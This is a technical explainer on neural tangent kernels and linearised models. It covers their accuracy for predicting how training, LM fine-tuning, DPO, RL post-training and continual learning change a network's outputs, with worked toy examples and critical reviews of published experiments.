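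Suppose K(x, x) is 2, K(x′, x) is 1, the residual is 1, and ηt, the learning rate times the number of steps, is 0.5. The predicted change is ½(1 − e⁻¹), or 0.32. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.05 would give 0.33. A single step at a learning rate of 0.5 would give 0.50, because it applies the full initial residual, while the residual shrinks over a run of small steps. As training continues, the predicted change approaches 0.5.

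For a whole training set, with inputs X and targets Y, the same argument gives

f_t(x′) = f₀(x′) + K(x′, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network before training, K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x′, X) is the row of kernel values between x′ and those inputs. As t grows, the exponential goes to zero and the formula approaches kernel regression, a standard method that predicts using a weighted sum of similarities to the training points.

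Residuals on different examples don't shrink independently. Suppose each of two training points has kernel value 2 with itself and 1 with the other, so that K has eigenvalues 3 and 1. At ηt = 0.5, the error the two points share has fallen to 22% of its initial size, and the difference between their errors to 61%. The linearised model therefore learns what similar examples have in common faster than it learns to tell them apart.

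The formula also covers deletion, since leaving out an example only removes its row and column from K. With two copies of the single example above, the predicted change on x′ at ηt = 0.5 is 0.43, compared with 0.32 for one copy. With more training, both predictions approach 0.5, so either copy is enough on its own. A linearised model accounts for this, unlike a sum of individual scores.

### Why very wide networks stay close to their linear model

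Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the kernel stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinite width, given a suitable scaling of the layers and infinitesimal training steps on the whole dataset. In this limit, the kernel depends only on the architecture. Under squared error, the trained network then makes exactly the predictions of kernel regression. Lee, Xiao and colleagues stated the result in terms of the linearised model in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (2019).

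A widened version of the two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x shows the mechanism. With n hidden units, let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼbⱼx

where the weights start as random numbers of typical size 1. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is then of size 1/√n, so a training step moves each weight by an amount of that size. The output still changes by an ordinary amount, because n weights each contribute about 1/n. The kernel K(1, 1) is the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over the hidden units. Averaging over many random units explains why it starts near the same value in every wide network. One step on x = 1 changes it by

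change in K(1, 1) = (4ηrf + η²r²K) / n

where f, r and K are the output, residual and kernel at x = 1 before the step. At n = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this gives the toy model's earlier rise of 0.42. At n = 1,000, with the same output, residual and kernel, the rise is only 0.00042. A very wide network can therefore fit its training data before the kernel has moved noticeably.

A layer width that is large enough for a shallow network may be too small for a deep one. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) analysed randomly initialised networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They found that the kernel's random variation and its expected change at the first training step both depend exponentially on the ratio of depth to width. If depth and width grow together, the kernel remains random and continues to change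 during training even in an infinitely large network.

*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) summarises the early experiments, which were encouraging. Jacot and colleagues found good agreement with the infinite-width kernel for fully connected networks with layers 10,000 units wide. On datasets of up to 256 examples, Lee and colleagues found that the linearised model closely matched the real network's loss and accuracy, and even its individual weights and outputs. The linearised model also matched a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 images, but Lee and colleagues seem to have stopped at a training accuracy just below 80%, and by then a gap in test accuracy was opening between the two models.

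### Standard image networks

The two-weight model shows what happens when the kernel isn't fixed. We train it with tiny steps on x = 1, y = 2, starting from a = b = 1. At ηt = 0.5 the closed form predicts that the output at x = 3 has risen by 1.90, but the true rise is 2.28. The prediction is too low because it assumes a fixed kernel, while K(1, 1) actually doubles from 2 to 4 over the full run, which speeds up learning. By the end of training, the two-weight model and its linearisation both output exactly 6 at x = 3, because any solution that fits the training point gives 6 there. Models that agree at the end of training may therefore have disagreed earlier, which matters for interpreting the experiments that follow.

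Matching accuracy is weaker evidence still. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 inputs can disagree on 20 of them if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Even where they choose the same label, one may be barely confident and the other almost certain. Forecasting what a training run does to a particular output requires the two models to agree input by input.

Samarin and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement. They trained LeNet (about 60,000 weights), AlexNet (about 60 million) and a linearised version of each with squared error. For LeNet on MNIST digits, they gave both versions the same starting weights and batches of data, and plotted the output for the correct class on several validation images during training. At standard width the two outputs diverged immediately. Networks three and five times as wide still didn't match their linear models, although the curves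 became more alike as width increased.

They also compared accuracy after 100 passes through the data. The AlexNet images came from ten similar classes of snake in ImageNet. "×60" means that every layer is 60 times as wide.

| Network | Images | Test accuracy, real (%) | Test accuracy, linearised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet ×60 | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
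| LeNet ×60 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet ×4 | Snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

On MNIST the linearised LeNet did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels, so its 60,000 gradient features added almost nothing. Widening the network closed the gap on MNIST but left a gap of 13 points on CIFAR-10. Each result comes from a single run, and the snake test set has only 500 images, but random variation of a few points can't explain gaps this large.

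Part of the problem is that the linearised networks couldn't fit their own training data. The linearised LeNet reached only 42.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fitting 50,000 images with ten outputs each means solving 500,000 equations with 60,000 unknowns, which is generally impossible. The linearised AlexNet had far more weights than equations (60 million against 130,000) and still reached only 54.7%. Samarin and colleagues suspect that many of its features are nearly redundant, because the feature matrix had a much lower effective rank than its size allows. They didn't rule out that a much smaller learning rate would have kept the real networks closer to their linear versions.

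### Adding higher-order terms

If curvature is what separates the two models, then including it should help. Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, tested this by keeping more terms of the Taylor expansion. Their model of order k is

f_k(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + first-order term + … + k-th-order term in (w − w₀)

Order 1 is the linearised model. Order 2 is exact for the toy model because its output, a·b·x, is a product of two weights.

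Bai and colleagues trained two plain convolutional networks and two residual networks on CIFAR-10, along with their expansions of orders 1 to 4. Each network and its expansions started from the same weights and used the same batches, random image changes and learning rates. They chose these settings, including a large initial learning rate, to suit ordinary training. This is a hard test because the weights move so far that a higher-order expansion is not guaranteed to be better than a lower-order one.

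They measured agreement directly, as the cosine similarity between how training changed the real network's outputs across the test set and how it changed the expansion's. A value of 1 means the two sets of changes are proportional. On the smallest network, agreement improved with each added order, and for orders 3 and 4 the similarity stayed above 0.8 throughout training. At 0.8, though, even the best rescaling of the approximation would miss 36% of the squared change in outputs. The measure also doesn't depend on overall scale, so it can't detect an expansion that moves every output twice as far as it should.

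Accuracy shows the same pattern. The real networks reached 81.6% to 91.7%. The linearised ones were typically 30 to 40 points worse, while the fourth-order ones came within 10 points on the plain networks and 13 on the residual ones. Bai and colleagues also proved that, for a two-layer network of width m, the error of order-k training shrinks in proportion to m^(−k/2). At a width of 10,000, that factor is 1/100 for the linearised model and 1/100,000,000 for the fourth-order one, but the error also depends on constants that may be large.

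With a Taylor expansion of order 2 or higher, training is no longer linear regression and the closed form is lost. Forecasting the result then requires training the expanded model, and each evaluation of that model takes more computation than evaluating the original network. Taylorized training is therefore useful for finding out what the linear model leaves out, but it doesn't avoid the computation of a training run.

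### Feature learning

The linear model mainly leaves out feature learning, the change during training in how a network represents its inputs. A linearised model's features stay fixed. The gradients at the starting weights determine which inputs it treats as similar, and training only adjusts how much each similarity counts. If the starting weights are random, they contain no information about the task.

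The model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights a, b₁ and b₂, shows the difference. The weights start at a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, so the initial kernel is K(x, x′) = x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂, which counts both inputs equally. Training on the single example x = (1, 0) with target 2 brings the weights to about a = 1.60, b₁ = 1.25 and b₂ = 0. The kernel of (1, 0) with itself rises from 1 to 4.12, and that of (0, 1) from 1 to 2.56, whereas both would stay at 1 in the linearised model. The trained network therefore responds more strongly to further updates along x₁, the input that was useful, than along x₂.

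Samarin and colleagues attribute the gap in their experiments to this process. The gap was larger on the more complex images, where learned representations should matter more. But accuracy gaps are indirect evidence, because a linearised network of ordinary width also has too few usable features. A kernel of infinite width doesn't have that shortage, so results from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), which Samarin and colleagues list for comparison, help to separate the two explanations. On CIFAR-10, the kernel reached 77.1% for one 21-layer design, while an ordinary network of finite width reached 83.3%. The ordinary network's 6.2-point advantage is much smaller than the 20 or more points that finite linearised networks lose.

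The scaling of the layers also affects how accurate the linear approximation is. The scaling that Jacot and colleagues analysed makes individual weights move much less than in ordinary networks. Bai and colleagues note that it improves the linear approximation but makes the fully trained network considerably worse. Much of what makes ordinary training work well therefore also makes the linear approximation less accurate.

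### Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

A linear model is better suited to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, because the network has already learned useful features during pretraining, the datasets are often small, and the weights don't need to change much. The closed form applies to any starting point, so w₀ can be the pretrained weights. But the theorem about infinite width doesn't cover this case, because it assumes random starting weights.

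In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, eight on single sentences and six on sentence pairs, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They averaged each result over five random samples of the data.

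They counted a fine-tuning run as kernel behaviour only if each step changes the output by about its first-order estimate and the output gradients stay roughly as they were before fine-tuning. They proved that both conditions hold as width goes to infinity if the pretrained network already solves the task in that limit, because the residuals are then tiny from the start and the weights hardly move.

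The condition is hard to check on real models. Malladi and colleagues measured the average size of the loss's derivative with respect to the output, which serves as the residual, in RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large. If the condition holds, this size should shrink as width grows. It was smaller in RoBERTa-large on four of nine tasks, the same on two and larger on three. This gives the condition little support, though the comparison doesn't isolate width because RoBERTa-large is also deeper.

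### Why the prompt matters

The assumption explains why the wording of a task could affect how linear its fine-tuning is. To classify a film review, one can append "It was ___." and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The task then resembles pretraining, and the pretrained model gets 79% of reviews right on the sentiment dataset SST-2 before any fine-tuning. The older approach attaches a new output layer, which contains no information about the task until it is trained.

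Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with kernel regression, using the eNTK at the pretrained weights as the kernel. With a prompt and 64 examples per label, fine-tuning by plain gradient descent reached 89.7% accuracy on SST-2 and kernel regression reached 89.2%. With a new output layer instead of a prompt, fine-tuning reached 85.6% and kernel regression 77.7%, even though the new layer had first been partly trained on its own.

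Kernel regression can fall further behind fine-tuning with a bad prompt than with none. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, the prompt was only a blank and a colon in front of the question. Kernel regression was 15 points behind fine-tuning with this prompt and 5 points behind with a new output layer instead of a prompt. Results were also poor on MNLI and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The template for these tasks joins the two sentences with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts for the poor results on all three datasets. Removing all the prompt text except the blank on SST-2 opened a gap of 10 points at 16 examples per label, which supports their explanation.

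### A kernel for Adam

Language models usually train with Adam, so the ordinary kernel describes the wrong steps. Early in training, with a small learning rate, an Adam step is close to a step that uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel by putting the sign into the inner product:

K_sign(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·sign(∇f(x))

Taking the sign of the training gradient can reverse a prediction. Suppose the output gradient is (3, 0.1) on the training input x and (1, −2) on x′. Their inner product is 2.8, so an ordinary step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. The signs of (3, 0.1) are (1, 1), so K_sign is 1 − 2 = −1, and a sign-based step that raises the output on x lowers it on x′. Swapping the two inputs gives 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so this kernel isn't symmetric. Standard kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues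 also tried a version that takes the signs of both gradients.

The approximation applies only to early training. Malladi and colleagues cite a concurrent proof that no kernel describes Adam in general. In their tests, fine-tuning with sign-only steps did about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, so simplifying Adam this way seems reasonable for short runs on small datasets.

### What matched and what didn't

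The table gives accuracy for Adam with 64 examples per label. The last column uses the kernel with signs on both sides. SST-5 is a five-level version of SST-2, MR contains film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | Pretrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Linearised (%) | Kernel regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
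| MR | 71.9 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| CR | 86.2 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 48.5 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 74.2 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 67.9 | 55.1 | 60.8 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 64.1 |

On the three two-way sentiment tasks, all the methods score within about a point of each other. On the last three tasks, kernel regression scores 7 to 13 points below fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues counted a task as solved if the kernel reached 90% of the fine-tuned performance. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and they found kernel behaviour on eight.

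These columns test different things, and neither predicts the result of training as the closed form does. For kernel regression, Malladi and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the kernel features and chose its settings on validation data. A good result means that the gradients at the pretrained weights contain enough information to solve the task, but not that fine-tuning finds the same solution. For the linearised column, they inserted the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion. This tests whether the output changes roughly linearly between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, but it can't predict the outcome of fine-tuning because it requires the fine-tuned weights.

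A kernel can match the accuracy of fine-tuning even when fine-tuning itself is not linear. On SST-5, kernel regression slightly outperformed fine-tuning, but the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights recovered only about two thirds of the improvement, so curvature mattered during fine-tuning. The kernel also solves AG News, a task about news topics, but the learning rate that worked best for Adam was large enough to take the run out of the linear regime.

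The thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues say they set by hand, were also generous. A task passed the linearity test if the linearised model recovered half the improvement from fine-tuning. It passed the test for fixed gradients if the kernel's entries changed, on average, by less than twice their size. The kernel in the two-weight model doubles, a relative change of 1, so it would pass easily even though the closed form is off by a sixth halfway through the run. On SST-2, the average relative change was 0.66 for plain gradient descent with 64 examples per label, so the kernel was far from constant.

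The effect of more data varied by task. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the kernel trailed fine-tuning in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 0.5 points at 16 examples per label, 3.6 at 64 and 8.5 at 512. On TREC, the gap shrank from 24 points to 9. Malladi and colleagues compared the kernel with fine-tuning only on scores for whole tasks. They didn't report how close the predicted and actual outputs were on individual inputs, so their results give little evidence of how well the linear model predicts any one answer.

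### Keeping the weights close on purpose

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep fine-tuning in the linear regime by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. It has the same form as the damping penalty in influence estimates, but it changes the actual training. They switched it off whenever moving away from the pretrained weights was still reducing the loss.

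Their main theorem bounds the difference between the outputs of the penalised network and those of its linearised version on the training inputs. It uses three quantities:

- E is the initial error, the length of the list of residuals before fine-tuning.
- A limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move.
- B limits how fast the output gradients can change, and so measures curvature.

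After training time t, the distance from the pretrained weights is at most 2AE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ. However long training continues, it never exceeds 2AE/λ, so a stronger penalty keeps the weights in a smaller region. The difference in outputs is at most

2A²E (4BE/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

Unlike the distance, this bound keeps growing with t, so it may be too loose to be useful for a long run. Even a very strong penalty can't bring it near zero. If A, B, E and t are all 1, the bound falls only from about 4.0 at λ = 0.1 to 2.5 at λ = 10 and 2.1 at λ = 100.

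The reason is that the proof compares a real network trained with the penalty to a linearised one trained without it. If the model is exactly linear (B = 0), the two are identical without the penalty, and adding it makes them differ. The penalty therefore reduces the error from curvature, but it also introduces a difference by restricting how far only the real network moves.

The theorem assumes squared error, infinitesimal steps and a constant penalty, and it requires A and B to hold throughout the region the weights pass through. The experiments used cross-entropy, the Adam variant AdamW and the selective penalty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that the insights still apply, partly because cross-entropy behaves much like squared error when two models' outputs are close. Their empirical check of the smoothness assumption is less convincing, because it measures how much the output varies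 between inputs, at weights sampled around the starting point, whereas the assumption concerns how much the output varies with the weights.

### The penalty in practice

The experiments used RoBERTa-base fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Malladi and colleagues had shown that, for plain gradient descent, LoRA approximately preserves the kernel if the thin matrices aren't too thin. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared the outputs of the real and linearised models directly, as well as their accuracy. CoLA is the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

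| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: distance from pretrained weights | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| CoLA: difference in outputs | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| CoLA: accuracy (%) | 79.67 | 80.15 | 80.24 | 79.57 | 74.59 |
| SST-2: distance from pretrained weights | 2.52 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| SST-2: difference in outputs | 2.79 | 3.40 | 3.22 | 2.30 | 1.71 |
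| SST-2: accuracy (%) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

The penalty barely reduces accuracy up to λ = 10. At λ = 50, it lowers accuracy by 5 points on CoLA and about 2 points on SST-2. The distance from the pretrained weights falls steadily as the penalty grows, but the difference in outputs doesn't, and on SST-2 it is larger with a weak penalty than with none.

The strongest penalty cut the distance on SST-2 by 88% but the difference in outputs by only 39%. If curvature were the only source of disagreement, the difference should shrink roughly with the square of the distance, which would leave about 1% of it. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore have another source. One possible explanation is that the experiments, like the proof, used a freely trained linear model for comparison.

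Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 with the strongest one. If these are averages per review in natural logarithms, 0.54 is about the divergence when one model gives a label 99% probability and the other gives it 55%, and 0.32 is about the divergence when the probabilities are 99% and 69%. So even under a penalty strong enough to reduce accuracy, the linearised model poorly predicts how confident the fine-tuned model will be on a given review.

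They also used the linear model to look for a link between the eigenvalues of K and accuracy after fine-tuning. In kernel regression the training error depends on these eigenvalues, so before fine-tuning they computed the ratio of the largest to the smallest, with a small constant added to both. The calculation used 32 training examples and took between half a minute and about four minutes per dataset. When the same layers were trained, datasets with a lower ratio mostly reached higher accuracy, but there were only four datasets, and they differ in difficulty for many other reasons. Within a dataset, the ratio was a poor guide to which layers to train. On IMDb film reviews it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 across four choices of layers, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

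## How one fine-tuning step changes responses it did not train on

A linear model of a whole fine-tuning run is accurate only if the weights stay close to their starting point, but a linear forecast of a single step needs just that step to be small. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used single-step forecasts to explain how fine-tuning changes the probability a language model assigns to responses it never trained on.

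The one-step formula in the opening section describes a model with a single output, but a language model has one output, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a step that makes one token more likely must make others less likely, even if they are unrelated to the training example.

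### The three factors

Suppose we take a step on the input x_u, whose correct next token is y_u, and watch the probabilities π on another input x_o. Ren and Sutherland write the change in the log-probabilities as a product of three factors:

change in log π(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

The error is of order η². Reading from right to left:

- G is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus the target (1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest). If the model gives "yes" 0.7, "no" 0.2 and "maybe" 0.1, and the correct answer is "maybe", then G is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9).
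- K is the eNTK, now a table with a row and a column for every token. It converts a push on each logit at x_u into a movement of each logit at x_o.
- A is the softmax term. It takes each logit's change and subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities at x_o. Adding 1 to every logit therefore has no effect.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with handwritten digits. A step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other 4s and for 9s, because the network represents the two digits similarly. It hardly affects predictions for digits that look different. Over many steps these effects add up, and the trained network gives pictures of a 4 a noticeable probability of being a 9.

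When a response has many tokens, the formula applies at each position. Fine-tuning normally uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the response's actual earlier tokens instead of its own guesses. The change in log-probability of one observed token is then a sum over all the tokens of the trained response. With 50 trained tokens and 40 observed ones, the total change has 2,000 terms, some positive and some negative. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this sum by analysing only the first token of the response.

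The kernel now depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so we can ask how training on one answer to a question changes the probability of another answer to the same question.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Some training methods also take steps that make a response less likely, which reverses the sign of the formula. Suppose we take a step against "maybe" in the example above, measure the effect on the same input, and let K be the identity table, so that each logit affects only itself. With a learning rate of 1, the logits of "yes", "no" and "maybe" change by 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. The average of these changes, weighted by probability, is 0.44. The logit of "no" rises by less than this average, so its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.14, although we took no step on "no".

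| Unit step on the logits | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Against "maybe" | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Against "maybe", twice | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Against "yes" | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Towards "no" and against "maybe" | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that a gradient step against one answer lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers tend to become less likely, especially if the model was already confident and the rejected answer was already unlikely. A step against the likely answer "yes" does not cause this drop here, because both alternatives become more likely.

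Repeating the step makes things worse. Each step makes the answer less likely, so the residual on "maybe" grows, from 0.90 to 0.98 after one step. In ordinary training, the residual shrinks.

At this step size, the first-order formula correctly predicts the direction of all three log-probability changes, but not their sizes. It predicts changes of 0.26, −0.24 and −1.34, while the true changes are 0.17, −0.33 and −1.43. The predicted gain for "yes" is about 50% too large.

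### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to a fixed reference model, usually the model just before DPO. In the decomposition, a DPO step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. Both pushes are scaled by β(1 − a), where β is a chosen constant and a lies between 0 and 1. At the start a is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the model separates the pair better than the reference does, so both pushes shrink.

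Earlier studies had reported that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland argue that much of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely. In off-policy DPO, people or another model wrote the responses in advance, so the rejected response may be very unlikely to begin with. In on-policy DPO, the model samples the responses itself, so the rejected ones are likelier and lowering their probability should cause less of this squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models that take images as well as text, attributing the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that still produce a large gradient after their loss has become small.

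The analogy with a single downward push does not hold when the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text. Their residuals then contain the same probabilities, which cancel, leaving a push up on one token and an equal push down on the other. As a result, in the last row of the table, "no" doubles its probability while "yes" loses some. Under DPO, squeezing can therefore come only from positions after the two responses diverge, where the downward push has no matching upward push in the same context. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated in real responses, where both pushes act together.

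### Tracking responses during training

They tested the account on four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues, or UltraFeedback, a set of rated responses to instructions. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred responses. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared 14 kinds of response, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and shuffled words, and measured each kind's average log-probability every 25 updates.

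| Response to a training prompt | During supervised fine-tuning | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Rises throughout | Falls, more slowly than its rephrasings |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of it | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall, more slowly than those of the rejected response |
| Rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than its rephrasings |
| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rises, but more slowly | Falls |
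| Shuffled words of the preferred response | Fall throughout | Fall |

The decomposition explains why the probability of the rephrasings rises and then falls. At first, learning the preferred response also makes similar text more likely. As the residual shrinks, this effect weakens, and the competition for probability outweighs it. Similarity also seems to depend heavily on style. Training on one of ChatGPT's rephrasings raised the probability of other ChatGPT text more than that of the original response, even when the other text had a different meaning.

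In the experiment, fine-tuning made answers to other training prompts more probable. This suggests a source of hallucination, since the model may answer one question with material it learned for another. The experiment does not show that the model actually gives such answers.

To look for the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland followed the preferred response token by token and recorded the probability of the model's top choice at each position. Over eight passes of DPO through the data, the summed log-probability of these choices rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90. The model became more confident in its top choices, as the squeezing effect predicts. But the top choice can change during training, so the measurement doesn't show that the probability went to the tokens that were most likely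 at the start.

If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. As a stronger test, the researchers first ran supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, then ran ordinary DPO. Compared with the standard procedure, this slowed both the fall in probability of other responses and the rise in probability of the top choices. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one, as judged by ChatGPT and Claude 3. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3. The new procedure also trained on more text, which may account for part of the gain.

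These results match the predicted directions and orderings. Ren and Sutherland didn't compute K for a language model, so they couldn't check the sizes of the measured changes against predictions.

### How stable is the relative influence?

The formula covers one step, but the experiments run for thousands of steps. The analysis extends the formula to the full run by assuming that the relative influence of one training example on different inputs stays fairly stable. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel, because the kernel's entries can grow or shrink as long as their order stays roughly the same.

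Ren and Sutherland checked this on a small digit classifier by computing the kernel between 200 images, 20 of each digit, over 1,000 passes through the data. The kernel's size changed a lot, but after about the first 30 passes, the ranking of which digits a training image influenced most was fairly stable. They compare the last 200 passes to fine-tuning. The comparison is generous because the classifier had by then seen the same images hundreds of times, while fine-tuning usually gives a model new data.

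For language models the kernel was too expensive to compute, so they tracked a lower bound on its size:

‖change in log π‖² / (‖A‖² ‖G‖²) ≤ η² ‖K‖²

The lower bound on the kernel K stayed relatively stable under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but it can do so even while the kernel itself grows or its ordering changes. The bound is also calculated from the measured change in the output, which K is supposed to explain. Because it concerns only size, it doesn't show whether an update pushes an output up or down. The sign was tracked separately, again from measured outputs.

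Ren and Sutherland's explanation for the shuffled responses also has a problem. They attribute the steady fall in these responses' probability to a very small K, which leaves no upward pressure on them. But in the formula, downward pressure from the training example also passes through K, so if K were zero, the probability would not change at all. Their own lower bound on K is also large for these responses, particularly late in fine-tuning, so K can't be very small there. They got the direction of the change right, but the negative influence needs another explanation.

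Later work has nevertheless built on the assumption. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) describes it as validated for language models, although a lower bound cannot establish that. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same update rule to derive how fine-tuning affects safety training. Its results also depend on a first-order approximation and an assumption about the kernel.

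### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training favours those with high rewards. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) adapts the decomposition to this setting. It weights each sampled token's residual by the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The predicted change is an average over the responses the model might sample.

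Tomihari also splits the kernel into two parts, following *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024). The representation part is the inner product of the two inputs' features, which are the final activations that the output layer turns into logits. The gradient part describes how a step changes the features and depends on the output layer's weights.

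The features of unrelated texts are rather similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, the representation part of a positively rewarded step raises the sampled token more than any other token, in every context. The model usually samples tokens that were already likely, so such steps tend to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens. When the reward is negative, the representation part lowers the sampled token instead, so this argument doesn't determine the effect of a batch with rewards of both signs.

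Tomihari tested the prediction on Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. The entropy of the first token, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell throughout training, and the responses became less diverse in meaning and style. The entropy was 1.52 after one pass on high-reward data and 2.44 after one pass on low-reward data. These results are in the predicted direction, but we would expect maximising reward to concentrate probability on highly rewarded responses anyway.

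According to the analysis, training the output layer alone before the full model should also make the gradient part more informative. Over three runs with this change, the reward rose faster early in full training. This supports the method, but no experiment compared a predicted change in probability with a measured one.

### Forgetting in continual learning

A model that keeps learning new tasks may lose old abilities. To study this, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the decomposition to single pairs of tokens. For an update token u and an observed token o,

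change in log π(o) ≈ η g_oᵀ K g_u

where g is the target minus the predicted probabilities, the negative of the earlier residual. In the yes/no/maybe example, suppose "yes" is the behaviour to preserve and the new data teach "maybe" on the same input. Then g_o is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) and g_u is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). With K as the identity, their product is −0.26, so the update makes "yes" less likely.

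Computing K still requires gradients through the whole network. Ren and colleagues replace most of this computation with similarities between the activations at each layer, which need only a forward pass. Their score takes little enough compute to recalculate during training, so they don't have to assume that relative influence stays stable.

They also checked the size of the predicted changes by updating on tokens from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and observing tokens from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The exact first-order estimate nearly matched the measured one-step change, but the score that takes less compute was less reliable. Before any fine-tuning on the new data, its absolute values had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of the exact estimate, but the signed correlation was close to zero. At that stage, the score indicated how strongly two tokens interacted, but not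 whether the update would help or hurt.

About 100 updates on similar data, less than 1% of the run, largely fixed this. For the part that passes through the network's layers, the signed rank correlation rose above 0.6, and the sign was right about 70% of the time, or about 90% for the strongest interactions. Ren and colleagues don't know why so little training helps so much. Their derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while their fine-tuning used AdamW, and they warn that the score may not match the sign of a full AdamW step.

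For longer runs, they distinguish forgetting by collision, where a few updates conflict strongly with an existing behaviour, from forgetting by erosion, where many weak conflicts add up. They use the squared length of g, which they call energy, to detect likely collisions. Energy is close to 2 when the model is confident in a wrong token. In the example, it is 1.34 for an update towards "maybe" and 0.14 for one towards "yes".

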